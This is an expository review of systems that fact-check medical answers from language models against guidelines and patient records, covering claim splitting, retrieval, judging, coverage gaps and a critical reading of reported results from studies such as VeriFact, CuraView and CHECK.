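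## Checking claims against guidelines and patient records

A checker can use a language model to compare a claim with the guideline text itself, which includes details that are hard to fit into triplets, such as the threshold, the age group and the strength of the recommendation. But the checker has to find the right passage among thousands and then understand it, and it can fail at either step. It can check claims about a particular patient against that patient's record in the same way.

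### From draft to corrected answer

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about cancer treatment in five steps. It writes an answer, splits it into atomic claims, retrieves guideline passages to judge each claim, rewrites the claims it judges false, and merges the corrections into a new answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o does the writing, splitting, judging and rewriting. Most other systems follow similar steps, though some leave out the rewriting.

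A developer first has to decide whether to give the model source passages before it writes. Vladika and colleagues give it the seven guideline passages most similar to the question. The system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* writes without any passages and searches only afterwards, once for each claim. Supplying passages beforehand should leave fewer errors to correct, but if the checker uses the same passages, it also lacks any information they leave out. Vladika and colleagues therefore search again for every claim, which raised both sensitivity and precision compared with reusing the first set.

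A program can split text crudely by cutting it at each full stop. In *VeriFact*, which describes a system for checking summaries of hospital stays, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) compared this with having a language model rewrite the text as simple statements. When they cut doctors' own summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the pieces could not be checked because they were fragments, vague remarks, questions or instructions. When the language model rewrote the same text, the share was 0.4%, and the model produced about 2.2 times as many statements.

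But a model that rewrites text can also make up claims. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions that the tests had not found, including an infection around the eye. The model produced the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no eye infection, though that test cannot examine the eye. Models also differ in which facts they extract. On *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems, Google's Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts, while Meta's Llama 3 extracted fewer and less consistent ones, and any claim the splitter leaves out is never checked.

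A more common danger is that a claim loses its condition. For example, "In patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60, stop metformin before the scan" can become "stop metformin before the scan", which applies to far more people.

To search the guidelines, a program cuts them into passages and compares an embedding of each passage with an embedding of the claim. Vladika and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), with neighbouring passages sharing 100 tokens so that a sentence at a boundary usually appears whole in at least one of them. They tried three to ten passages per claim and settled on seven, because more passages brought in more irrelevant text. Chung and colleagues retrieved single facts, which are much shorter, and their results were still improving at 50 facts.

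Search errors are hardest to notice when the retrieved text covers the right drug but the wrong patients, or gives the general rule without its exception. The checker then judges the claim competently, but against the wrong text. Searching more than once may help. *Step-by-Step Fact Verification System for Medical Claims* (Vladika, 2025) tested a method that verifies a claim over several rounds, and it did better than the usual approach on three sets of medical claims.

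The judging step can use two or more verdicts. Vladika and colleagues use only true and false. Finer verdicts are more informative to a clinician, but models are poor at assigning them. On *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset with five verdicts, humans chose the right one 88.9% of the time and GPT-4o 67.5%. GPT-4o's F1 was 83% for supported claims, but only 45% for partly supported claims and 45% for refuted claims, which a safety check exists to find. Humans scored 84% on refuted claims and 79% on partly supported ones.

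The judge's behaviour also depends heavily on its prompt. With no worked examples in the prompt, the judge that Vladika and colleagues built caught 44% of false claims, and 95% of its flags were correct. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its flags were correct. They chose to use four examples, reasoning that the rewriting step could dismiss a false alarm but couldn't fix an error that hadn't been flagged. For the same reason, they rejected combining several verdicts on each claim, because doing so caught fewer false claims even though it raised F1 slightly.

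In the last step, the model rewrites each claim judged false, using the passages found for it, and the checker judges the new version. This loop runs at most three times. If the checker wrongly judged a true claim false, the rewrite can introduce an error into the answer, which can't happen in a system that only flags claims.

### One answer, four claims

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 40 can stay on metformin, and whether she must stop it for a scan that uses an iodine-based contrast dye. The model replies:

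"With an eGFR of 40, she can stay on metformin if the benefits outweigh the risks. She must stop if her eGFR falls below 20. Because her eGFR is between 30 and 60, she should also stop it before the scan."

The checker has the US drug label for metformin and the doctor's question. It splits the answer into four claims but drops the condition from the last one.

| Claim after splitting | What the source contains | First verdict | Claim after rewriting |
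|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's eGFR is 40 | The question gives an eGFR of 40 | True | Unchanged |
| A patient with an eGFR of 40 can stay on metformin if the benefits outweigh the risks | The label tells doctors to weigh benefits and risks if eGFR falls below 45 during treatment | True | Unchanged |
| Patients must stop metformin if their eGFR falls below 20 | The label sets the limit at 30 | False | Patients must stop metformin if their eGFR falls below 30 |
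| Patients must stop metformin before a scan with iodine-based contrast | The label limits this to certain patients, including those with an eGFR between 30 and 60 | False | Patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60 must stop metformin before a scan with iodine-based contrast |

The label contains nothing about this woman, so a checker that used only the label might have rejected the first claim. Vladika and colleagues count the question as a source for this reason. The third claim is a real error, and the check corrects it. The fourth is a false alarm, caused when the splitter dropped a condition that the original answer had stated correctly. The rewrite happens to restore it. In the second round, the checker searches again and finds that the label supports both new claims. The model then merges them into the answer, so the doctor now reads that the limit is 30.

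The same fault can also hide an error. If the model had written "because her eGFR is 25, she can continue on a lower dose", the splitter might have produced "her eGFR is 25" and "some patients with reduced kidney function can take a lower dose of metformin". Both claims are true, but the splitter removed the mistaken connection between them.

If each judgement and each rewrite takes one call to the model, the answer in this example needs eleven calls: one to write, one to split, four to judge, two to rewrite, two to judge again and one to merge. Each call that judges a claim also includes seven passages, totalling at most about 3,600 tokens. Vladika and colleagues report that checking and rewriting used around ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

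### Results on cancer and neurology questions

Vladika and colleagues tested their system on 215 questions in four sets. They used the first set, on prostate cancer, to choose the prompts and settings. The second covered prostate and breast cancer. The third consisted of anonymised cases from a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The fourth contained neurology questions that other researchers had written. Medically trained people judged every verdict.

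| | Prostate (used for tuning) | Prostate and breast | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Atomic claims | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Specificity | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Precision | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The sensitivity of 78% comes from the questions on which the researchers tuned the system. On the other three sets, the checker missed about half of the false claims. Its specificity was very high throughout, so it rarely raises a false alarm and a clinician could look into every flag, but the absence of a flag is much less informative. The graph checker that Alber and colleagues built showed the reverse pattern, catching most of the harmful passages but also flagging more than half of the harmless ones.

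On the tumour-board cases, an estimated 6.5% or more of the claims the checker accepted were false, compared with about 2% on the tuning set. The checker flagged at least one claim in 80% of the tumour-board answers, so it flagged at least 32 claims. At a precision of 85%, about 27 of those were false. These 27 were only 46% of the false claims, so the checker accepted roughly 32 others, or nearly one per answer.

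The abstract gives more flattering numbers, with "up to" 50% of answers improved and 80% of hallucinations detected. The 50% is the tumour-board result. The 80% belongs to a different model, Google's MedGemma 27B, on the tuning set. The main system detected 50%, 38%, 25% and 0% of hallucinations on the four sets. Vladika and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly here, for one category of error alongside inaccurate information, missing information and missing context. Such hallucinations made up at most 2% of claims, so each detection rate is based on a handful of cases and could easily have been different.

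In an earlier preprint on the same system, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) gave the balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on tumour-board cases as 78% in the text and 91% in a table. Neither figure matches the reported sensitivity of 44% and specificity of 100%, which average 72%. The journal version gives 72% in both places.

It is hard to know how far to trust the improvement on the tumour-board questions. These were the most realistic questions, and the guidelines had no ready-made answers to them, so there was more to correct. But one medically trained scientist rated them under supervision, whereas four blinded physicians rated the second set. The researchers also wrote the questions in the first two sets, 110 of the 215, from the same guidelines that the checker searched, so the source was bound to contain the answers. In a clinic, the source often won't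 contain the answer.

A further experiment used AMEGA, a benchmark of 20 patient cases with 1,337 scoring criteria based on guidelines. Checking raised the scores of all 16 models tested, and small models gained most. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, rose from 20.2 to 24.6, and GPT-4o rose from 25.4 to 26.5. Vladika and colleagues also compared their method with self-refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and revises it without looking anything up. Self-refine raised GPT-4o's score to 28.3, significantly higher than its score with checking. The two methods performed about equally well on three newer Gemini models.

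This counts somewhat against the view that a model needs an outside source to find its errors. One reason may be that the models had read guideline passages before writing their first answers, so self-refine was not working from memory alone. Another may be that a revision can score a point by adding a recommendation the first answer left out, while a claim-by-claim check only corrects what is already there. However, self-refine does not link claims to passages or record a verdict on each one, so a clinician cannot inspect how a claim was checked.

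### Why a citation is not yet support

Many medical chatbots attach references to their answers, but a reference supports a claim only if the cited passage establishes it for the same patients, dose and outcome. For example, a chatbot could link to the correct drug label for metformin while falsely stating that the eGFR cut-off is 20.

Ji and colleagues warn about a subtler mismatch, in which a passage reports a correlation but appears to support a claim about treatment. For example, a study that found patients who took a drug lived longer would seem to support the claim that the drug prolongs life, but healthier patients may have been more likely to receive it.

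Even when a claim is correct, its link may point to the wrong passage. Vladika and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could trace each claim to the guideline passage it came from. Its first choice was correct for 75% of claims, and its top three included the correct passage for 91.9%. Showing clinicians all three passages instead of only the first would therefore make them more likely to see the right one, but would give them three times as much to read.

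Such mistakes matter because links are persuasive. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted recommendations more when these were shown as separate claims linked to guidelines. Developers who display links should measure how often each linked passage supports its claim, separately from how often the claims are true.

### Text and graph together

MedRAGChecker, the system by Ji and colleagues that adds a knowledge graph to a text check, merges the two results into one score. If *p* is the probability of support from the text check and *g* is the graph's score, both between 0 and 1, then

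logit(*P*) = *β* × logit(*p*) + (1 − *β*) × logit(*g*)

where *P* is the final score, *β* is a weight between 0 and 1, and logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x* ÷ (1 − *x*). The logit of 0.5 is zero, and it grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so a confident source counts for more than a hesitant one. If the system cannot link the claim to the graph, it uses *p* alone.

Suppose a model's answer includes the claim that patients with asthma can safely take propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that can narrow the airways. If the text check gives this claim 0.9 and the graph gives it 0.1, their logits are 2.2 and −2.2. With equal weights the logits cancel out, and the final score is 0.5, which doesn't indicate whether this dangerous claim is true or false. With a *β* of 0.25, the graph has three times the weight of the text, and the score falls to 0.25. Ji and colleagues chose the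 weight by trying many values on a separate set of claims and keeping the one that worked best. A hospital with a different graph would have to choose the weight again.

To keep costs down, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split answers into claims and judge them, then trained four smaller medical models to imitate it. The combined verdict gives each small model more weight on the kinds of verdict it is good at. It matched GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims, but this mostly reflects claims that the passages did not settle, where the F1 was 95%. The F1 was 53% for supported claims and 41% for contradicted ones. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4.1, so a verdict that copied one of its mistakes counted as correct. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o often disagreed on questions from the public, which makes GPT-4.1 a doubtful standard for those questions.

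Adding the graph changed many verdicts, and not always in the same direction. With GPT-4.1 as the text check, the share of claims marked as contradicted fell from 21.8% to 18.6% for one answering model and rose from 38.8% to 77.8% for another. These numbers don't show whether the verdicts improved, so Ji and colleagues asked people to judge claims whose verdicts the graph had changed. The text check alone matched their judgments on 63.4% of these claims, and the combined version on 69.8%. The graph therefore helped slightly on these claims, but the combined system still got about three in ten wrong. Ji and colleagues recommend using it for screening and debugging, with human oversight when the stakes are high.

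### Claims about one patient

A checker needs the patient's record to verify claims about that patient, such as whether they have asthma or had an operation last Tuesday, because guidelines don't contain this information. The record may run to hundreds of notes by different authors, and some of the notes may contradict each other. Otherwise, the steps are similar to those for checking a claim against a guideline.

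VeriFact, the system by Chung and colleagues, splits both the summary and the record into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 facts from the record, each with the date and type of its source note, and a language model classifies the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. In one example, according to the summary, doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, they had done so for a procedure and removed the tube soon afterwards. The patient did have septic shock and a breathing tube, so a clinician who skimmed the summary would be unlikely to notice that the reason was wrong.

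The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one summary by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that split and judged the text. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians per statement. On the model's summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict for 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of whole sentences.

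Chung and colleagues compare their 92.7% with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%, and suggest that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician. This comparison is too generous to VeriFact, partly because the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims. More importantly, VeriFact was scored against a majority verdict, which smooths out individual mistakes, whereas each clinician was scored against another fallible clinician. Suppose there were only two possible verdicts and clinicians made mistakes independently. Two clinicians who agree on 88.5% of claims would then each be right about 94% of the time, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and 0.94² + 0.06² is about 0.89. That is better than VeriFact's 88.8% on atomic claims. On sentences, where clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time, the same calculation gives about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact.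 It would be fairer to say that VeriFact is as good as a typical clinician or slightly worse, which is still impressive for a model that hospitals can run on their own computers.

The clinicians' labels are also least reliable for suspected errors, the claims that matter most. When at least one of the three clinicians judged that the record did not support a claim in a model-written summary, agreement between pairs of clinicians dropped to 34%. A two-to-one split gives one agreeing pair out of three, or 33%, so the panel typically split on a suspected error. Some of these claims must have been open to interpretation, and for others one clinician had probably found a note that the other two had missed. A checker's sensitivity measured against these labels is therefore uncertain, however many claims the dataset contains.

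Performance was lower on the summaries that doctors had written, with 79.2% agreement on atomic claims even after the two negative verdicts were merged into one. The doctors had drawn on conversations and on notes from other wards that MIMIC-III lacks, so much of what they wrote was not in the record. If a doctor edits a model's draft and adds what the patient told her that morning, the checker will therefore become less accurate on that draft, even though a doctor has reviewed it. In *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the final release of the dataset, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) also caution that results from one hospital's records may not carry over to hospitals that document care differently.

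A list of retrieved facts does not show how they relate to one another. CuraView, which Ye, He and colleagues (2026) built to check discharge summaries, turns each patient's record into a small knowledge graph of diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates. It then gives each sentence of the summary one of four grades: strong support, weak support, no support or contradiction. Weak support covers indirect evidence, such as when a summary states that a patient has diabetes but the record shows only long-term metformin. A weak grade is sensible here because doctors sometimes prescribe metformin for other conditions.

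On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, CuraView caught 90.9% of contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it flagged as contradictions actually were. Its F1 score was 83%, compared with about 64% and 63% for two simpler methods. CuraView's performance depended a lot on how its graph was built. Instructions written for medical records cut the average number of items per patient from 240 to 58 and joined seven disconnected pieces into one, and F1 was 43% higher than with graphs built without them.

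However, a language model had planted these errors by altering true sentences, for example by changing a daily aspirin dose from 81 to 325 mg or "no history of diabetes" to "history of diabetes". Ye and colleagues trained the checker on errors that the same model had made for other patients. The breathing-tube error, in which only the cause is wrong and every element is real, does not fit neatly into any of their seven error types. CuraView's sensitivity to mistakes that models make on their own could be well below 90.9%.

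Some record checks need no language model to reach a verdict. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) splits both the summary and the record into statements and compares them using fixed tests for reversed negation, different numbers, events in the wrong order and conclusions that do not follow. A similarity score helps match statements that are worded differently. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the method reached a precision of 89% and a recall of 82%. Fixed tests give the same verdict every time, and an engineer can trace the rule that produced it. They also cannot share the blind spots of the model that wrote the summary, as VeriFact's judge might. They are likely to work less well when the evidence is spread over several notes and needs interpretation.

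*Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a method in which a language model sees the claim and the layout of the hospital's database, but never the patient's data. The model writes a database query to test the claim, and an ordinary program runs it. If the claim is "her latest eGFR was 52" but the recorded value is 25, the query would return the row with the result and its date, so a doctor who cannot read the query can still see the error. The method suits laboratory values, prescriptions and dates, which hospitals keep in tables. Other information, such as the reason for a breathing tube, is usually in the notes, which the checker still has to read.

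## Claims that the source does not cover

The developer has to decide in advance what the system should do with a claim that the source does not cover. The right choice depends on why the source does not settle it, but a checker usually returns the same verdict whatever the reason.

### Kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is absent from the source | A checker has only a heart guideline, and the model gives a dose of nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection | A broader source |
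| The fact is present, but the search missed it | The metformin label has a rule about scans with contrast dye, but the search returns only passages on other topics | A better search |
| Medicine has no settled answer | The model states that a healthy 80-year-old should start a statin to prevent a first heart attack | New trials |
| The claim concerns one patient | The model states that a woman's cough began before she took enalapril, a blood-pressure drug, and the checker has only the drug label | Her record, or a question to her |
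| Every fact is true, but the inference is wrong | The model correctly states that enalapril can cause a dry cough, then blames it for a cough that began before the first dose | A check of the reasoning |
| Something essential is missing from the answer | A timeline of a patient's illness omits the stomach bypass that helps explain it | A list of what the answer must include |

The table includes wrong inferences and omissions because an answer can contain either error even if all its facts pass the check. Neither is strictly a coverage gap, since the sources cover every fact in the enalapril example and an omission leaves no claim to check.

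Developers need to distinguish facts that a source lacks from facts that the search missed, because the remedies differ. UMLS has no link between appendicitis and appendectomy, so no search could find one there. The metformin label contains the rule on contrast dye, so if a search misses it, the developer should improve the search before paying for another source.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how much a typical medical search misses. They took 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and listed 1,924 facts that good answers would need. A search program returned 16 passages per question from a mixed collection of medical texts. Medical experts found that these passages contained only 40.7% of the necessary facts, and that for 31% of the questions none of the 16 was relevant.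 The experts judged only the retrieved passages, so some of the missing facts may not have been in the collection. A checker that searches separately for each claim should do better, because a claim is a more precise query than a question.

Quoting too little of a source can also create an apparent gap. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 questions about American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it recommended advising a patient about low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation mentioned the aspirin and not the week. When another language model searched the guideline sections Claude had read, the share of supported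 claims rose to 85.1%, so about three-quarters of the apparent gaps came from the choice of quotation.

The best of the 14 models reached only 92.8% after this second search, although a language model had written the questions from the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues describe these conditions as close to a best case. Coverage is likely to be lower on questions that were not written from the guidelines.

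### How many real questions a source can answer

In *Clinical questions in primary care*, Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues (2022) asked 31 doctors at two practices in Lisbon to write down the questions that came up during appointments. Two researchers then spent up to 30 minutes on each question and found answers to 191 of the 206 (92.7%). For 187 of these, the answer was in a clinical summary, a regularly updated reference work such as UpToDate that condenses the evidence on each topic.

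Guidelines answered only 3 of the 19 questions that the clinical summaries had left unanswered. The researchers consulted guidelines only when the summaries had failed, so guidelines might have answered many more questions on their own. But adding them to a system that already has good clinical summaries may not extend its coverage much. The figure of 92.7% describes a search through several large reference works and then the research literature, so it does not apply to a system that checks answers against a single guideline.

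The result also depends on who searches. In *Straight to the point*, an evaluation of the reference work DynaMedex, at least one of two reviewers found an answer to 259 of 265 questions, or 98%. For 18 questions, only one reviewer found the answer, because the two had used different search terms. On average, a single reviewer found answers to 250 questions and missed 15, and DynaMedex contained answers to at least nine of those 15. People can also find fewer answers in a larger source. In the trial *To Compare PubMed Clinical Queries and UpToDate in Teaching Information Mastery*, doctors in training found answers to 76% of questions with UpToDate and 43% with a filtered search of PubMed, though PubMed indexes far more material.

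An answer in a reference work may still rest on weak evidence. Of the questions from Lisbon, 74 were about a specific decision, such as which treatment to choose. The researchers could answer 11 of these with a strong recommendation and 18 with a weak one. The reference work gave no grade for 21 others, and the answers to most of the rest drew on several recommendations.

Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, examined 76 European and American heart guidelines published between 2013 and 2024. Only 14.1% of the 10,923 recommendations were based on the highest level of evidence, which requires several randomised trials or one large one, while 46.0% were based on expert opinion alone. The share with top-level evidence hardly changed over the period and was 16.2% in the 2024 guidelines. The guidelines nevertheless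 classed 48.9% of their recommendations as strong, so at least 71% of the strong recommendations lacked top-level evidence.

A checker that finds a recommendation in one of these guidelines will return "supported" whether the recommendation is based on large trials or on a committee's opinion. A doctor who sees only that verdict may think the question is settled. The guidelines print the level of evidence beside each recommendation, so the checker can easily show it with the verdict.

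A similar distinction applies to claims about one patient. In its review of earlier work, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about patient records, distinguishes missing information from uncertainty that remains after a system has considered all the available evidence. A missing blood test result is an example of the first, and a doctor can order the test. More information about the healthy 80-year-old might help with the decision about the statin, but it wouldn't supply the trial evidence that medicine lacks.

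### Wrong inferences and omissions

Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks, and physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. A checker that caught every knowledge error but no reasoning errors would therefore remove only 28% to 36% of them. The real share could be higher, because some faulty reasoning produces a false statement that a source contradicts, such as a wrong date.

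The 64% to 72% range is probably less precise than it looks. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* advises caution because the finding comes from one study and one dataset. Physicians also find such errors hard to classify. In an earlier version of the study, seven medically trained annotators reviewed models' answers about 20 published cases, and their agreement on the type of hallucination was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

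*Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures* describes the real test behind the enalapril example. The prompt made clear that the patient's cough had begun before she took the drug, but some models blamed the enalapril and advised stopping it. HLTH (2026), an organiser of health-technology events, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes concluded that the cough came first but then failed to apply that conclusion. A patient who followed the advice could leave her blood pressure untreated and still not know why she was coughing.

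A checker could split such an answer into four claims: she takes enalapril, she has a dry cough, enalapril can cause a dry cough, and enalapril caused her cough. Her record supports the first two claims, and the drug label supports the third. Only the last is false, and neither source mentions it. Even if the splitter keeps that claim, the checker will find that the sources don't cover it, unless it compares the date she started enalapril with the date her cough began and applies the rule that a cause must come before its effect. Developers should therefore make the splitter keep each causal link as its own claim, and test the checker on those claims separately.

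Omissions are even harder to check. In the earlier version of their study, Kim and colleagues show a timeline that GPT-4o wrote for a patient with weakness, bruising and loose teeth. The timeline left out his stomach bypass six years earlier, which had probably prevented him from absorbing enough nutrients. Of the three annotators whose comments appear, one called this a crucial omission and the other two marked problems with dates instead.

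In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, along with 1,000 variants of those cases. Panels of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A perfect check of every claim would therefore have prevented fewer than one in five severe errors. To find omissions, a checker would have to take each guideline recommendation that applies to the patient and look for it in the answer.

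### CHECK and its second detector

In *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) describe their system CHECK, which has a separate verdict for answers the source does not cover and sends those answers to a second detector. A language model first judges whether the source supports an answer, then separately judges whether the source contradicts it, and the two judgements together give four possible verdicts.

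| | Source contradicts the answer | Source does not contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Source supports the answer | Judgement error | Fact |
| Source does not support it | Hallucination | Coverage gap |

A judgement error means that the source contradicts itself or that the judge misread it. If the judge checked only whether the source supports a claim, it would group hallucinations with coverage gaps, as the graph checker by Alber and colleagues did.

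The second detector uses no source. It runs the finished answer through five language models, one token at a time, and records the probabilities that each model gives to the possible next tokens. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues reason that models tend to agree about facts but hesitate or disagree when an answer is made up. They measure hesitation with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose an answer so far reads "metformin is ruled out below an eGFR of", and the next token is the number. If the model assigns a probability of 97% to 30 and 3% to 20, the entropy is 0.13, using natural logarithms. If it divides the probability equally among four numbers, the entropy is 1.39, which suggests that the number is a guess.

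Entropy alone would miss a model that is confident and wrong, so CHECK also measures disagreement between models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P* log(*P* ÷ *Q*)

*P* and *Q* are the probabilities that two models give to the same token. If the models agree exactly, *D* is zero. If one model gives 90% to the token "30" and 10% to "20", and the other gives the reverse, *D* is 1.76. A classifier trained on answers that the source check has already labelled combines many of these measurements to estimate the probability that an answer is a hallucination.

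The detector cannot recognise a falsehood that all the models have learned from their training data, because their predictions will be confident and consistent. It might well miss the enalapril error for this reason. HLTH points out that training data contains many cases in which this class of drug causes a dry cough.

CHECK combines the two results as follows.

| Source check | Second detector | What CHECK does |
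|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | Accepts the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | Marks the answer as a hallucination, which a model can then rewrite |
| Hallucination | Fact | Alerts the user and sends the answer to a person, since the model may have learned a falsehood |
| Fact | Hallucination | Alerts the user and sends the answer to a person, since the reasoning may be faulty |
| Coverage gap | Either verdict | Uses the second detector's verdict and flags the answer for a person to confirm |

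Under these rules, disagreement helps identify the likely kind of error. The rules do not cover judgement errors, and a person still has to look at every coverage gap.

The second detector was right 91% of the time on answers about clinical trials. About 80% of the labelled answers were factual, so a program that called every answer factual would have been right about 80% of the time. The labels came from the source check, so the detector would have learned any mistakes in them. They also covered only clear facts and hallucinations, but CHECK relies on the detector's verdict for claims that the source does not cover.

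To test the detector on gaps, people reviewed the ten it had rated most likely to be hallucinations and the ten it had rated least likely. They agreed with it on 19 of the 20. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 75%, and the review left out the gaps with middling scores, which are the hardest to judge. The reviewers also found that many of the low-scoring gaps were not gaps, because the source contained the information in different words and the judge had missed it.

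### What the fall from 31% to 0.3% measures

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. They tested the model with only the trial's title, with its full record from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and with a structured summary of that record. The judge compared all the answers with the summaries.

| What the model received | Facts | Hallucinations | Coverage gaps | Judgement errors |
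|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full registry record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Structured summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

According to the abstract, CHECK reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. But in this experiment CHECK only counted the errors, which became rarer because the answering model received better information. Given only a trial's title, the model had to guess the results, but the summary let it copy them from the same text the judge would use. The experiment is good evidence for giving a model the right text before it writes, but provides little evidence about how well a check afterwards removes errors.

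Llama 3.3 70B both answered the questions and judged the answers, so it could have marked its own misreadings as correct. A Llama model also wrote the summaries (version 3.3 according to the main text, 3.1 according to the supplement). People reviewed a sample of the summaries, but any mistake in the rest would have counted as fact.

A sample summary in the supplement describes a trial of an experimental cancer treatment as "successful in demonstrating the efficacy and safety" of the treatment. The trial included 11 children and had no comparison group, so it cannot establish either. If a model repeated the statement, the judge would still have good reason to label it a fact.

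The 0.3% rate, which the paper compares with error rates in giving drugs, counts only answers that the judge marked as contradicted by the source. If all the answers classed as coverage gaps or judgement errors were false too, the rate would be 3%.

The gaps shrank for much the same reason as the hallucinations. A model that has only a title invents details, many of which the summary doesn't mention. A model with the full registry record can give true details that the summary leaves out, and Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues think this explains many of the gaps in that condition. The 16% therefore partly reflects information lost in the summaries. A developer who condenses a source to make it easier to search should expect the same effect.

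The researchers wrote all 15 questions about standard parts of a trial, such as its purpose, eligibility rules and outcomes, which a registry record is meant to contain. The 2% therefore doesn't mean that the source covers 98% of what doctors want to know. A coverage figure always depends on the questions and the model's answers as well as the source.

### Release, label, withhold or send to a person

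A system can do four things with a claim that the source leaves unsettled. Suppose a hospital's system writes 1,000 answers a day with seven claims each, and the source covers 90% of the claims. That leaves 700 unsettled claims a day. Suppose 70 of these are false.

| Response | False claims that clinicians see | True claims that clinicians lose | Extra work each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the claim | 70, unmarked | None | None |
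| Label the claim | 70, marked as unsettled | None | Clinicians have 700 labels to consider |
| Withhold the claim | None | 630 | Clinicians look elsewhere for what they need |
| Send it to a person | Those that the reviewer misses | Those that the reviewer wrongly rejects | 700 reviews, with a delay for each |

Releasing a claim that the source does not cover takes the least effort and suits statements that could do little harm. However, readers then cannot distinguish it from a claim that passed the check. If a hospital tells its staff that the system checks every answer, they may reasonably believe that a source supports the whole text.

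A label avoids this only if it gives the reason. "No source found" might mean that the search failed, that the source does not cover the topic, or that the claim is about the patient, and a doctor would respond differently to each. Vague wording in the answer is a poor substitute for a label. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, counts a reply such as "I don't know, but it usually depends on..." as a claim, because the reader still comes away with the unsupported statement.

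Withholding every claim that the source does not settle is the only way to keep clinicians from seeing any false ones, but missing advice can also harm patients. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for following the worst of the AI systems. That figure overstates the harm of withholding, because a doctor who gets no answer from a computer will usually do something anyway, but it does show that withholding is not a safe default.

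Withholding a claim can also make the rest of the answer more dangerous. Suppose a model writes "She can take ibuprofen. Avoid it if she takes lithium", and the source covers only the first sentence. Ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels, so removing the second sentence would leave advice that might harm her. A system that withholds claims should keep warnings and exceptions with the statements they limit.

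A developer can also tell the model not to fill gaps in the source material. Mohammadi gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of three-part questions about immigration, education and software. Without instructions about gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When he told them to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something, the rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. With these instructions, Llama failed to answer only 7% of the parts that it could have answered, and Claude answered all of them.

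The models still overstated what the material contained. For example, they turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement of 6.5 for all programmes. The medical equivalent would be turning "consider" into "prescribe". Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found added claims like this in 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while a stronger judge found them in 17% and 19%. A lenient checker can miss these claims because they go only slightly beyond the source.

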